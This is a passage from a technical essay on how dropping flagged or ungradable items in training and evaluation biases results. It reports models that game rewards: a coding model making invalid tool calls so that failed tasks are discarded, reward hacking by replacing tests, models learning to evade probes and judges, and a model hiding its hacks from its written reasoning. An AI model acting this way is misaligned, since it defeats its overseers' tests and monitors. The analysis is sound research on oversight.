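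With this baseline, F's logit stays constant, but its probability changes because it also depends on the other logits. In the example, A's logit rises and B's falls by the same amount. These are the probabilities at four points in training, assuming that the updates follow the average push exactly.

| | A | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| F at its highest | 33.9% | 33.9% | 32.2% |
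| Later | 71.4% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Later still | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |

At first B loses more probability than A gains, and F picks up some of the difference. After A overtakes B, A's growth reduces F's share, which eventually approaches zero. F's true quality does not affect the calculation. The table would be the same if F were the only complete proof in the set and A were merely an adequate one that the evaluator could follow.

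The last stage is slow because, when B has nearly disappeared, almost every graded answer is an A with a reward equal to the baseline, so the pushes shrink. A real training run could stop with a fair amount of F left. The model would then sometimes give an answer nobody has ever judged, at a rate that depends on when training ended.

### Flag seeking in a coding assistant

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes behaviour very close to flag seeking in Composer, a commercial coding model made by Cursor. Cursor trains Composer partly on the reactions of real users. The model reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

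This is the hard-task case from the derivation, where a model that expects to fail a task does better if its output is dropped than if it is graded. The developers fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. They do not report how common the behaviour became, so the case is evidence that flag seeking happens outside toy models, but it does not show how large the effect usually is.

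A second incident was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the developers had not noticed and changed the reward. They could not simply penalise questions, because a question is often the right response to a vague request. A developer whose evaluators flag difficult answers has the same problem, because an answer that an evaluator cannot judge may be excellent, unlike an invalid tool call, which is always a fault.

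### Dropping hacks that a monitor detects

The fullest comparison of dropping with penalising comes from research on reward hacking. Developers can run a monitor (a program or model that looks for hacks) and either drop the outputs it flags or reduce their reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests both on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with ten random seeds per condition.

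Wong and colleagues' main environment has 992 programming problems for training. A program earns 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. The environment is deliberately flawed so that the model's program can replace the tests meant to grade it. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training used GRPO for 400 steps. They counted a run as reward hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers or the model's accuracy fell below half its original level. With no monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

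They then used perfect labels to drop every hack. They also excluded the dropped answers from the baseline, so the direct push on a hack was zero, as in the second row of the first table. Reward hacking still took over in four of the ten runs.

This happened because the labels covered only some of the answers that tried to replace the tests. An answer counted as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward. Answers that tried to replace the tests but failed even their own version also stayed in. In the run that Wong and colleagues examine, these two kinds of answer came to make up most of what was left after dropping. The model never trained on a hack, but it kept training on similar answers, and the reward did not penalise hacks.

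The three-answer example leaves this out because it gives each answer a separate logit. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same weights, so raising the probability of one answer also raises the probability of similar ones. F can therefore become more likely if training rewards a very similar answer, even when F itself contributes no update.

Dropping flagged outputs may also have made replacing the tests look more successful than it was. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 20% of problems whether or not its program replaces the tests. Out of 100 programs that replace them, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. If 70 of the wrong ones pass their own tests, the monitor flags those 70. Dropping them leaves 30 programs, of which 20 are correct. Programs that leave the tests alone are all kept, and 20% of them are correct. In the kept data, replacing the tests appears to raise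 the success rate from 20% to 67%, so training reinforces it. Wong and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it is consistent with what they observed.

The same could happen with an evaluator who is unsure. A mathematician might accept a dense proof when it checks out and say "I can't judge this" when something in it seems off. The dense proofs that remain in the training set would then be right unusually often, so the model would learn to write densely. The mathematician would also flag more of its proofs, even though the developer chose the neutral baseline.

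### Monitors that make mistakes

Real monitors miss some hacks and flag some honest work. Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor, a probe of the model's activations, which they had trained on unrelated examples of deception, and a larger language model acting as a judge. On a set of test answers, the probe caught 51% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the other answers. The judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%.

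Subtracting 3 points from flagged answers did not work well with either the judge or the probe. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. The models trained with the judge finished only slightly better at programming than the original model, and those trained with the probe finished slightly worse.

Penalties did better when the monitor's mistakes were random. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels, and these simulated monitors matched or beat the probe and the judge at 90% and even at 70% accuracy. A model can learn which hacks a real monitor tends to miss, but random misses have no pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues also calculated that, at 90% accuracy, a hack earns 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.8 on average. An honest attempt averages more, about 1.25 points, given a 35% chance of solving the problem and a 10%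 chance of a mistaken penalty.

If the developer drops flagged outputs instead of penalising them, the same monitor removes nine hacks in ten, but the tenth still gets its full 3.5 points with nothing to offset it. Training therefore still reinforces hacking, about a tenth as strongly as it would without a monitor. A penalty can remove the incentive to hack, while dropping alone can only make the model learn to hack more slowly.

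Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the sensitivity of the monitor, and whether flagged outputs were penalised or dropped. They also measured the share of the reward that came from the monitor. Fewer runs ended in hacking when that share was larger. Small, infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all.

### What penalties do to the monitor

Stronger penalties caused other problems. The harshest version doubled the penalty and scaled it with the probe's score, so nearly every answer was penalised to some degree. In 40% of those runs, the model collapsed and returned only wrong answers. Useless answers that avoided the flag had scored higher than sincere but wrong answers that the probe flagged, even though the useless ones were worse in every other respect. Training therefore made the useless answers more common.

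A less visible problem was drift in the model's activations. Wong and colleagues measured it by using the probe to score the same answers from both the trained model's activations and the original model's. After ordinary penalties, scores from the trained model's activations were 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the probe had become less able to recognise the same text.

In one penalised run, the probe got worse at detecting hacks even though hacking never took hold. The model's answers looked normal throughout, but the share of a fixed set of hacks that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the outputs would have called the run a success and been left with a much weaker monitor, though this result comes from a single run.

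Dropping flagged outputs avoided this problem completely when the monitor was a probe. Wong and colleagues found no drift in those runs, although hacking still emerged in forms that the probe had never been able to detect. With language-model judges, dropping flagged outputs worked no better than penalising them.

The pushes in the three-answer example may explain the difference. The table uses the neutral baseline of 0.286 and a penalty of 1.

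| Reward before any penalty | Push if not flagged | Push if flagged and dropped | Push if flagged and penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 0 | −0.29 | 0 | −1.29 |

Under the penalty, escaping the flag gains a full point for any answer, good or bad. Training therefore always pushes towards weakening whatever feature of the activations sets off the probe. Under dropping, escaping the flag gains 0.71 for an answer that earns the reward and loses 0.29 for one that does not. These pressures partly cancel out, so the probe's signal may survive. Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for why judges should be different.

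Dropping flagged outputs can still teach a model to avoid the flag, because it favours rewarded hacks that escape the monitor over those that do not, as the first row of the table shows. Ward and colleagues tested penalising and filtering in six toy environments whose monitors could detect only certain hacks. With both methods, the trained models hacked almost entirely in undetected ways. The researchers had chosen environments where penalties were known to fail like this, so the result does not show how often it happens in practice.

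### Results in two other environments

Wong and colleagues repeated the comparison in two less tidy settings. In the first, the model answers patients' medical questions, some of which suggest a wrong diagnosis, and the hack is to agree with the patient. Penalising with a probe did not reduce this. The researchers then dropped flagged outputs instead of penalising them, made the probe more sensitive and replaced hard questions with easier ones. The hacking rate fell by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw, while performance fell by only 1.2 points.

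At that sensitivity the probe flagged 48% of the innocent answers in a test set. If it behaved similarly in training, the developers dropped nearly half of the innocent answers and lost very little. This is encouraging for anyone who wants evaluators to flag freely, at least when every question still has several graded answers.

The second setting was writing short biographies, where the hack is to invent facts to seem detailed. The same changes to the probe reduced hacking by only 9 points, and dropping did slightly worse than penalising would have. Penalties from a more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier prompts, reduced hacking by 86.2 points. Neither dropping nor penalising is better everywhere, and the quality of the monitor seems to matter more than what the developer does with its flags.

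### Easier problems and less hacking

One finding supports exclusion. Wong and colleagues made easier versions of the programming set, all the same size, and trained models on them without a monitor. At the start of training, the model solved 20% of the standard problems, 38% of a medium set and 49% of the easy set. Reward hacking took over in all ten runs on the standard set but in only six of ten on the easy set.

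A difference of four runs is small, and if difficulty had no effect, all four clean runs would still land in the easy group about 4% of the time. But hacking also began 70 steps later on average on the easy set, which is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers continued the easy runs to 800 steps to see whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking, and the frequency of hacking barely changed.

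The formula for GRPO in the first section helps explain this. If the model never solves a problem honestly and one of its 16 answers is a successful hack, that answer gets a push of 3.87. If eight answers earn the reward, each gets a push of 1. Training therefore reinforces a hack much more strongly on a problem that the model cannot otherwise solve. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that more frequent correct answers limit hacking.

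Dropping hard tasks could make a model more honest as a side effect, which would partly offset its loss of skill. But Wong and colleagues ranked problems by the model's own success rate, so the benefit depends on how much the problems evaluators flag overlap with those the model often fails.

### From "this is a hack" to "I cannot judge this"

The monitors in these experiments flagged answers they judged to be hacks, not answers they were uncertain about. The researchers therefore aimed for fewer flagged answers, and they could check the true labels to see whether they had succeeded. A flag that means "I cannot judge this" does not indicate whether the answer is bad, so pushing the model away from such answers could remove its best work along with its worst.

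A training algorithm handles a dropped answer in the same way whatever the reason for dropping it. For both kinds of flag, then, dropping an answer is equivalent to giving it the baseline reward, and there is a risk that training rewards similar answers that avoid the flag. The specific rates do not carry over from one kind of flag to the other. The figure of four runs in ten comes from a small model in an environment with a loophole that earned a high reward, and this loophole created much of the pressure. An answer that is merely difficult to judge may have no such advantage.

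It can even be good for a model to avoid flags that mean "I cannot judge this". If evaluators flag proofs because they are disorganised, the model may learn to set out its steps clearly, which lets evaluators check more of its work. But a proof can also avoid a flag by looking simpler than it is. The evaluator is then too confident in its grade, and a proof with an error it missed can get the full reward. Dropping flagged proofs favours both kinds of proof equally, so the benefit depends on how well the evaluator grades the proofs it does not flag.

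### A penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google shows how a penalty can change what a model discloses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The LessWrong post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

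During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

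Google treats the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Dropping every answer whose reasoning admitted a hack would have been gentler than penalising those answers, but it would have biased training in the same direction. Each dropped answer would in effect have received the baseline reward, while a hack that the model didn't admit would have received its full reward. As long as hacks received more than the baseline, training would still have favoured not admitting them.

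This could affect honest work too. Suppose a model writes the same correct proof twice, and in one version it adds that the fourth step may have a gap. The evaluator might flag that version because of the remark, and the developer would then drop it. The other version would get a good grade and become more likely. Over many such pairs, the model would learn to leave the doubt out, even though nobody had penalised it for admitting doubt. A developer who wants to keep such remarks needs to make sure that they do not affect whether an answer is graded.

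## How excluded items disappear from measured performance

A developer could detect the harms described so far by testing the trained model on the tasks that evaluators flagged. But testing needs reliable grades, as training does, so items that nobody can grade are usually left out of the test set too. The developer then measures the model only on the kinds of task it was trained on, where the damage is least likely to show.

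### Reported and actual accuracy

Suppose the developer tests a model on 1,000 new tasks with the same mix as before. The evaluator again flags 180 and grades the other 820. For simplicity, assume all 820 grades are correct. The model is right on 95% of the graded tasks (779) and 40% of the excluded ones (72). The developer reports 95%, but the model is right on 851 of the 1,000 tasks, or 85.1%.

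Let $c$ be coverage, $a_k$ the accuracy on kept items and $a_x$ the accuracy on excluded ones. The actual accuracy $a$ and the amount by which the report overstates it are

$$a = c\,a_k + (1-c)\,a_x, \qquad a_k - a = (1-c)(a_k - a_x)$$

Here the overstatement is 0.18 × 0.55, or 9.9 percentage points. If the evaluator had flagged only 2% of the tasks, the same gap in accuracy would have added 1.1 points.

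The reported score also does not reflect changes in performance on the excluded tasks. If the next round of training cut accuracy on those tasks from 40% to 10%, actual accuracy would fall to 79.7%, but the developer would still report 95%. The AUROCs in the cardiac-arrest study likewise could not reflect changes in performance on the excluded cases.

With output-level flags, a score can rise without any improvement. Say a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the evaluator grades every answer. After more training, it still solves the same 60, but 20 of its 40 wrong answers have become too convoluted to judge. Dropping those 20 raises its score from 60% to 75% (60 out of 80). Readers could detect this from the fall in coverage from 100% to 80%, but only if the developer publishes coverage next to the score.

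### Worst-case bounds

The developer doesn't know $a_x$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula gives

$$c\,a_k \;\le\; a \;\le\; c\,a_k + (1-c)$$

Bounds of this kind, which assume nothing about the missing data, are associated with the economist Charles Manski. In the example, the bounds run from 77.9%, if the model fails every excluded task, to 95.9%, if it solves them all. Their width equals the excluded share, $1-c$, which is 18 points here.

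A larger test wouldn't narrow the range. With a million tasks and the same flag rate, it would still be 18 points wide. The usual margin of error covers only random sampling error among the kept items. For 820 tasks it is about 1.5 points either way, which would give the developer a narrow range of 93.5% to 96.5%, well above the true 85.1%.

The bounds also show that a ranking based on the kept tasks may not hold for the full set. A rival model that scores 90% on the same kept tasks could score anywhere from 73.8% to 91.8% overall, which overlaps the first model's range. The rival would be the better model overall if it solved 114 of the excluded tasks and the first model solved 72.

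If the developer assumes that the model finds the excluded tasks no easier than the kept ones, the upper bound drops to 95%. That assumption is plausible, though people and models often disagree about which tasks are hard. Grading a sample of the excluded tasks would narrow the range much further. If 30 of the 820 grades could be wrong, as in the original example, the range widens to 74.9% to 98.9%.

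### What SWE-bench Verified left out

Exclusion on this scale is normal in AI evaluation. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, consists of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the issue and the code and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

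The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They judged that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks would take over an hour, but only 45 of the final 500, or 9%, were that long. OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could, so those 45 are probably all that survived the review. If so, the review removed about 88% of the long tasks and 63% of the shorter ones.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) counted only three tasks that take more than four hours. Tasks that take under 15 minutes needed five changed lines on average. Brand and Denain accept that the selection of tasks was necessary, but say it leaves a "somewhat biased subset" of real coding. Every issue in that subset is clearly described, and every solution is well defined.

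Scores rose sharply on the new benchmark. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 33.2% of its tasks, up from 16% on the original. OpenAI acknowledged that easier tasks might explain part of the increase, so it also compared scores within each difficulty category. Those scores would have stayed the same if the review had only favoured easy tasks, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest categories, which contain most of the tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that the review had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

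A rough calculation supports OpenAI. Suppose GPT-4o had solved none of the original tasks that take over an hour. It would have solved about 20.6% of the shorter ones, and raising the shorter tasks' share of all tasks from 77.8% to 91% would have lifted its score only to 18.7%. A shift toward easier tasks among the shorter ones could also have raised the score, but it would have to be large to explain a 17-point rise.

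The comparison within categories has a weakness, though. The reviewers estimated how long each task would take assuming it had no problems, so a task with a vague but workable description could count as a 15-minute fix even if the hard part was working out what the user wanted. Removing such tasks would also raise scores within a category, and OpenAI thought its filter was probably overzealous.

### Faulty tasks and tasks beyond the evaluator

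Most of these flags meant that something was wrong with the task. The reviewers thought 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had descriptions that were too vague. One task was to fix a program that ignored a setting. To pass the test, the fix had to display a warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see. Failing that test is no evidence that a model is bad at programming, so removing the task makes the score more accurate.

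The worst-case bounds don't apply to tasks like this, because they assume the score should cover every excluded item. But the score should cover a sound proof problem that no available mathematician can grade, because users may well bring such problems to the model. The model has a real success rate on these problems, but nobody has measured it.

It can be hard to tell a vague task description from one the reviewer lacked the background to understand. OpenAI's reviewers were not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, although they had time to study the code. Some may have called a description vague when a regular contributor would have understood it. Brand and Denain likewise think the review removed some issues that were solvable with more context. A developer who records only that a reviewer rejected a task can't later find out which reason applied.

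### The 2026 audits

The benchmark still had many faulty tasks after two-thirds of its tasks were removed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required details such as a specific function name, and others checked for features that the task description did not mention.

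That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But some models had seen the answers. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

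The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject good fixes but not tests that accept bad ones. A developer who removed only the faulty tasks that such an audit found would raise scores. If the model that scored 80.9% had failed all 82 of them, removing them would raise its score to almost 97%.

OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation too. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of the 731 to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

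Yet the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Removing broken tasks can therefore either lower or raise a score.

### Disputed comparisons

Benchmarks for evaluators have the same gap. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge answers to questions about images. For everyday prompts, three people compared two answers, and the researchers dropped the pair if all three disagreed or most called it a tie. For mathematics and specialist knowledge, they dropped 20% of the prompts because a model's ten answers were all right or all wrong. They then dropped 40% of the remaining samples because experts found flaws in the reasoning behind a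 correct answer, which left about 48% of the original set.

These choices are reasonable, because a test that asks which answer is better has no right response to a tie. The exclusions also removed some very easy prompts, so they did not simply make the test easier. But the best judges chose correctly only 72% of the time, even on comparisons that people could settle. A reward model in use also has to score pairs that people dispute, and the benchmark does not measure how well it does that.

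### Inconclusive answers in firearms studies

Forensic scientists have argued for years about unjudged items in tests of firearms examiners. An examiner compares marks on bullets or cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired them), an elimination (different guns did) or an inconclusive result. The researchers running the tests know the source of each specimen, but researchers disagree about how to count the inconclusive answers.

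*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), an FBI Laboratory study, tested 173 examiners. Of 2,842 usable comparisons between bullets from different guns, the examiners wrongly declared 20 to be matches, correctly eliminated 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive. The error rate depends almost entirely on how the inconclusive comparisons are counted.

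Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, made the same calculation for a subset of the examiners. They separated the examiners who had made at least one elimination based on microscopic marks from those who had made none, because some laboratories forbid such eliminations.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, all examiners | Error rate, examiners who made such eliminations |
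|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Leave them out | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Count each as half an error | 33.4% | 29.8% |
| Count them as errors | 66.2% | 58% |

These are the worst-case bounds again. For all examiners, the lowest and highest rates are 65.5 points apart, which is the share of inconclusive answers. Luby and Kadane note that US Food and Drug Administration guidance on diagnostic tests in effect uses the same two extremes as lower and upper bounds.

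Leaving out inconclusive answers can hide how often examiners fail to reach the correct conclusion. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. When the cartridge cases came from different guns, examiners correctly said so 99.1% of the time if inconclusive answers are left out, but only 63.5% of the time if they are included.

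Leaving out inconclusive answers also hid a difference in difficulty. Beretta pistols leave fewer useful marks than HiPoint pistols, and examiners more often declined to judge their cartridge cases. When examiners did give a conclusive answer, they recognised matching cases almost perfectly for both guns, so a researcher who looked only at those answers would have found the guns equally easy. With all answers included, examiners identified 99.3% of the HiPoint matches and 87.4% of the Beretta matches.

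Examiners gave inconclusive answers in 35.9% of comparisons between different guns but only 6.5% of comparisons within the same gun. An inconclusive answer was therefore evidence that the guns were different, much as an evaluator's flag can be evidence that a proof is flawed.

### Indeterminate results in medical tests

A medical scan can also fail to give a clear answer. For instance, calcium in the heart's arteries can make a CT scan of them unreadable. Researchers comparing such scans with a more reliable test have sometimes left out patients with unclear results. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography angiography* calls this the least preferred method because it can bias results in the scan's favour.

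In an invented example, 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it are scanned. The scan is unclear for 20 patients in each group. Among the rest, it correctly detects the disease in 76 of the 80 who have it and correctly rules it out in 72 of the 80 who don't. The scan's sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 90% if the unclear scans are left out, but 76% and 72% if they all count as mistakes.

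*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the stricter calculation, "intention to diagnose", which counts an unclear scan as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. This is the same as the lower worst-case bound. The paper also recommends publishing positive, negative and indeterminate results separately, in a table with three rows instead of two, so that readers can do other calculations.

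The reason a result is unclear also matters. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* distinguishes scans that nobody can interpret, perhaps because the image is poor, from results that fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. It reports that Shinkins and colleagues proposed handling the two differently, since only the in-between results carry information about the patient.

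### Rules for reporting

Both fields have moved toward reporting unjudged cases. Guyll and colleagues support publishing counts for every type of decision, and they calculate accuracy with and without the inconclusive ones. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* requires authors to describe how they handled ambiguous results. In *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) propose that laboratories separately address whether an analyst followed the method and how well the method distinguishes matches from non-matches.

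In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every AI benchmark leaderboard should include an audit trail with the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. A developer who followed similar rules in the 1,000-task example would report 95% on 820 graded tasks, 180 ungraded tasks with the reasons each was flagged, and a range of 77.9% to 95.9% for all 1,000 tasks. This takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has the numbers.

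Omitting the unjudged cases is sometimes fair. Guyll and colleagues give the example of comparing examiners' skill across studies whose specimens differ greatly in difficulty. If every inconclusive answer counted, the scores would partly reflect how difficult the specimens were.

### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

Monson and colleagues object to counting every inconclusive answer as an error. They argue that an examiner who gives one has made no claim about the source, and so cannot be wrong about it. Damage or corrosion can leave too few marks for anyone to decide, and an examiner who admits this avoids a guess that could help convict an innocent person. They also object that adding inconclusive answers to false matches misleadingly combines two different things. The same objection applies to evaluators, since a developer who scored every flag as a mistake would encourage them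 to guess.

However, treating inconclusive answers as correct creates the opposite incentive. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, point out that an examiner who answered "inconclusive" for an entire career would never make an error. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, count handwriting examiners' inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct answers. This works as long as readers see both the error rate and the rate of correct answers, because they then won't mistake a low error rate for high accuracy.

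Luby and Kadane instead try to estimate how many inconclusive answers are due to the examiners. Suppose a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners call everything inconclusive and the other six never do, the cause is probably the examiners. If all eight call the same one of four items inconclusive, it is probably the item. Luby and Kadane calculate each examiner's and each item's rate of inconclusive answers, and compare how much the two sets of rates vary:

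$$r = \frac{\text{variance between examiners}}{\text{variance between examiners} + \text{variance between items}}$$

They then count a share $r$ of the inconclusive answers as failures. For pairs from different sources, $r$ was 15.5% in a large fingerprint study and 74% in the bullet study, among examiners who had made eliminations based on microscopic marks. Firearms examiners therefore differed widely in how readily they declined to answer, while the fingerprint examiners mostly declined to judge the same items.

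A developer could apply this to flags if several evaluators saw each item. A high $r$ would suggest that some evaluators flag tasks that others can grade. A low $r$ is harder to interpret, because evaluators will all flag a task if it is faulty or if it is sound but none of them is skilled enough to judge it.

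## Deferral, sampled expert review and other alternatives to dropping

If some evaluators can grade items that others flag, a developer can reassign those items instead of dropping them. In the general method, called learning to defer, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to send to someone else, usually a person. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this work involves one model and one human, and the system learns its rule from a fixed set of past decisions.

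When deferral works, it avoids all the problems with dropping items described so far. If a competent expert promptly grades all 180 flagged items in the 1,000-task example, hard tasks again make up 20% of the training set, and the model gets feedback on them. A flag no longer changes the reward for an answer, and the developer can report accuracy on all 1,000 tasks. The 30 unnoticed errors remain, because nobody flagged those items.

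### Queues and delays

Expert time is limited, so deferred items have to wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a system that receives a language model's answers one at a time and either accepts each one or sends it to an expert. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The queue holds eight questions. Experts clear one question in a round with probability 0.35, so they can review at most about a third of the questions.

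If waiting cost nothing, Chow's rule would send the expert every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. The cost of waiting lowers that threshold. Even when the queue is empty, it is at most

$$1 - \left(0.25 + 0.65 \times \frac{0.03}{0.35}\right) \approx 0.69$$

The second term in the brackets is the expected loss from waiting. The experts have a 65% chance of not getting to the question in its first round, and after that it waits almost three rounds on average. The threshold falls further as the queue grows, and once eight questions are waiting, the system cannot defer any more.

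Saketos and colleagues' system then accepts the model's answer. In training, though, an item that experts never reach usually has no grade. Suppose evaluators flag 18 of every 100 items and experts have time to review 6. After 1,000 items, 120 of the 180 flagged items are still waiting. If training goes ahead without them, the developer has dropped them, even if the records list them as deferred. If the experts started with the quickest items, the dropped ones are also the hardest.

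A late grade may be less useful too, because after many updates the model may no longer write answers like the one the expert graded. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, list this among the general problems with human labels. Lykouris (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describes a similar problem on social media platforms, where posts not sent for review never get a label and congestion delays labels for the rest. Asking experts to work faster may reduce their accuracy, which *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats as varying with workload.

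Sometimes nobody reviews the deferred items. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that searches the web when it is uncertain and, if that doesn't help, flags the item for human review. According to a footnote, the researchers did not implement human review and use the term to mean that they excluded these items from automated evaluation. That is fine for a study of the judge's accuracy, but a developer who copied the design would be dropping items.

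### When nobody is competent

A developer can also have one AI judge defer to another. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) starts with a cheap, weak judge and moves to a stronger one only when the first is not confident enough. The developer still has to decide what to do with the items that the last judge declines.

Deferral can do harm on the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, where human judgement fails systematically. The expert may replace an evaluator's admission that they cannot judge an item with a confident but wrong grade, and the error then goes unnoticed.

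Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) instead considers a system whose training labels come from the same fallible people who handle its deferred cases. In a simple version of the model, 80% of the experts are always right about group A and guess about group B, while the other 20% do the reverse. An expert chosen at random is then right 90% of the time on group A and 60% on group B. Keswani and colleagues prove that training on the experts' combined answers does not shrink this 30-point gap. They propose matching experts to cases by background, which helps only if someone is good at each kind of case.

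### Grading a random sample

Experts who have no time for 180 tasks may have time for 30. Say the developer picks 30 of the excluded tasks at random and the experts find that the model got 12 right. The estimate for the excluded tasks is 40%, give or take about 17 points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.175$$

That is a wide margin, but the excluded tasks are only 18% of the set, so it adds about 3 points of uncertainty either way to the overall figure. The developer can report 85.1%, with a range of about 82% to 88%. With no review, the worst-case bounds were 18 points apart. Even ten reviews would have cut the overall margin to roughly 5.5 points either way.

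The sample has to be random. Suppose the model is right on 32 of the 40 easy flagged tasks and 40 of the 140 hard ones, again 72 of 180 in total. Busy experts might prefer tasks they can settle quickly and take all 30 from the easy group. They would find about 24 correct answers, or 80%. The developer would then report an overall accuracy of 92.3%, give or take 2.6 points, when the true figure is 85.1%. Choosing the easiest flagged items recreates the skew that the flags caused, and the margin of error does not account for it.

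For the same reason, experts who cannot grade a sampled task should say so rather than swap it for an easier one. If 5 of the 30 sampled tasks remain ungraded, they represent 30 of the 180 tasks. That adds 3 points to the overall range, and a larger sample would not remove those points.

Sampling some items that nobody flagged is also worthwhile. A random 82 of the 820 kept items would contain about three of the 30 unnoticed errors, enough for the developer to learn that the evaluator misses some. Saketos and colleagues describe a system without such checks, which receives the right answer only when it defers. In a version that relied on its running average, the estimates for some kinds of answer became too high, so it stopped deferring them and never got the labels that would have corrected the estimates. Their own algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until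 enough reviews have come in.

### Training on the sample

Reviewed items can also be used for training. Each flagged item had a one-in-six chance of review, so each of the 30 reviewed items gets a weight of 6, and together they count as 180. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this method, inverse-probability weighting, but it is better justified here because the developer sets the probability of review. That probability is above zero for every flagged item, including the 20 tasks in Korean, and no hidden feature of an answer can affect it.

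In the example of the 100 similar-looking proofs, the evaluator flagged 30 flawed proofs and 10 valid ones, which left 20 flawed and 40 valid proofs in training. If experts review a random half of the flagged proofs, they will find about 15 flawed and 5 valid. With a weight of 2, these count as 30 and 10. The weighted training set then has 50 of each, and the model learns the true rate.

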